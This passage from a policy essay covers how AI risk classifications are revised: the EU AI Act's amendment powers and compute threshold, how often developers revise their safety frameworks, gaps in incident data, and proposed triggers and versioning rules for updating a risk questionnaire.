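Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to the Annex III list without a new law if the use falls in one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of uses already listed. The Commission considers evidence of past harm when deciding. Adding a ninth area takes ordinary legislation. The Commission can also remove a use this way if it no longer poses a significant risk. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a change, which they can extend by another three.

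The Commission can also reduce the requirements for high-risk systems without reclassifying them. Under the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it has until August 2027 to specify which requirements it may limit for those covered by product-safety law that already gives equal or better protection.

Article 51 gives the Commission a similar power over the compute threshold, so that it reflects the state of the art, but it is hard to decide which way to move it. If the threshold is meant to catch a fixed level of danger, it has to fall as developers get more capability from each operation. At the estimated sixfold gain a year, two years of progress would lower the threshold from 10^25 operations to about 3 × 10^23, which would catch many more models. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as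 those models improve.

Comparing a model with the most advanced ones has the same flaw as choosing a patient's triage level by the number of free beds. A model could drop out of the strict category because competitors had overtaken it, even though it was as dangerous as before. A fixed standard of danger avoids this, but the list of regulated models would keep growing. The Commission could limit the burden by testing models that cross a lower threshold instead of imposing every duty on them.

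From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, but only legislators can change it.

Developers revise their own frameworks much faster. Anthropic issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025, reducing four capability levels to two. Together, the three companies issued nine versions in about two years, compared with five versions of the ESI in 24 years.

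Fast revision is reasonable when models change every few months. But the developer has an interest in where its thresholds lie, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision reflects new evidence or convenience. The developer could make this clearer by classifying its recent models under both the old and new versions and publishing any differences.

### Incident data for recalibration

Recalibrating a risk level requires its rate of harm, which is the share of systems at that level that caused harm. Current sources mostly provide a partial count of the systems that caused harm. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect cases largely from news reports, so they over-represent harms that journalists find interesting. Neither shows how many similar systems ran without trouble.

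Official incident reporting is only beginning. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU authorities, and California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. That office will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. For high-risk uses in the EU, reporting starts with the other duties in December 2027, so the first full year of data will not be complete until the end of 2028. Even then, providers of low-risk systems will not have to report incidents, although an unnoticed rise in harm would matter most at that level.

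Changes in risk are also hard to detect when a level contains few systems. Suppose a level contains 400 systems, and about 2% of them, or eight, normally cause harm each year. If the regulator investigates whenever 14 or more cause harm in a year, it will raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal years and detect a doubling of the risk nearly three-quarters of the time. With only 100 systems, a threshold of five would detect a doubling 37% of the time. Regulators in small countries would therefore need to pool their data.

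### Triggers for revision

Questionnaires need frequent revision because an outdated one produces the same error on every new system. But each new version makes the previous validation study partly obsolete and forces users to learn new rules, and firms may have designed a product around the old risk level. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the AI Act's July 2026 changes as its first formal amendments since its adoption in June 2024. They took effect three days after publication. Companies welcomed the later deadlines, but three days' notice would be far too short for a change that added duties.

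The two needs conflict less if regulators reassess individual systems quickly and change the instrument slowly. These triggers would be a reasonable start:

| Trigger | Correction |
|---|---|
| New purpose, model version, tool or permission; a serious incident; or two years without review | Reassess that system |
| The harm count for a level reaches its alarm | Move the cut-off, or strengthen safeguards at that level |
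| Raters split on a question, or more than 10% lack the information to answer it | Rewrite the question |
| A court ruling or amendment changes a legal term | Rewrite the affected questions at once |
| A higher level proves no more harmful than a lower one, and new questions do not help | Test a replacement |

The last trigger should be applied carefully, because effective safeguards can make a system at a high risk level look harmless. The two-year and 10% figures are judgements that a regulator should adjust after a pilot.

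A regulator could release changes at most once a year, apart from urgent legal corrections. Before each release, it should run the new version on stored cases with known answers and publish how many systems would move up or down, as Seiger and colleagues did for the Manchester scale. It should not release a version that moves many known high-risk systems down unless it explicitly decides that the reduction in false alarms justifies this. Systems already on the market could keep their level until their next reassessment, unless there is evidence that they are dangerous.

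Courts also need to know which rules applied when a provider classified its system. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the amendments to the law so that lawyers can compare the old and new versions. A regulator should make its questionnaire as easy to compare by numbering and dating every version and keeping the old ones public. Each provider would record which version it used along with its answers, so a judge could tell whether an answer was wrong when given or had been correct and later went out of date.
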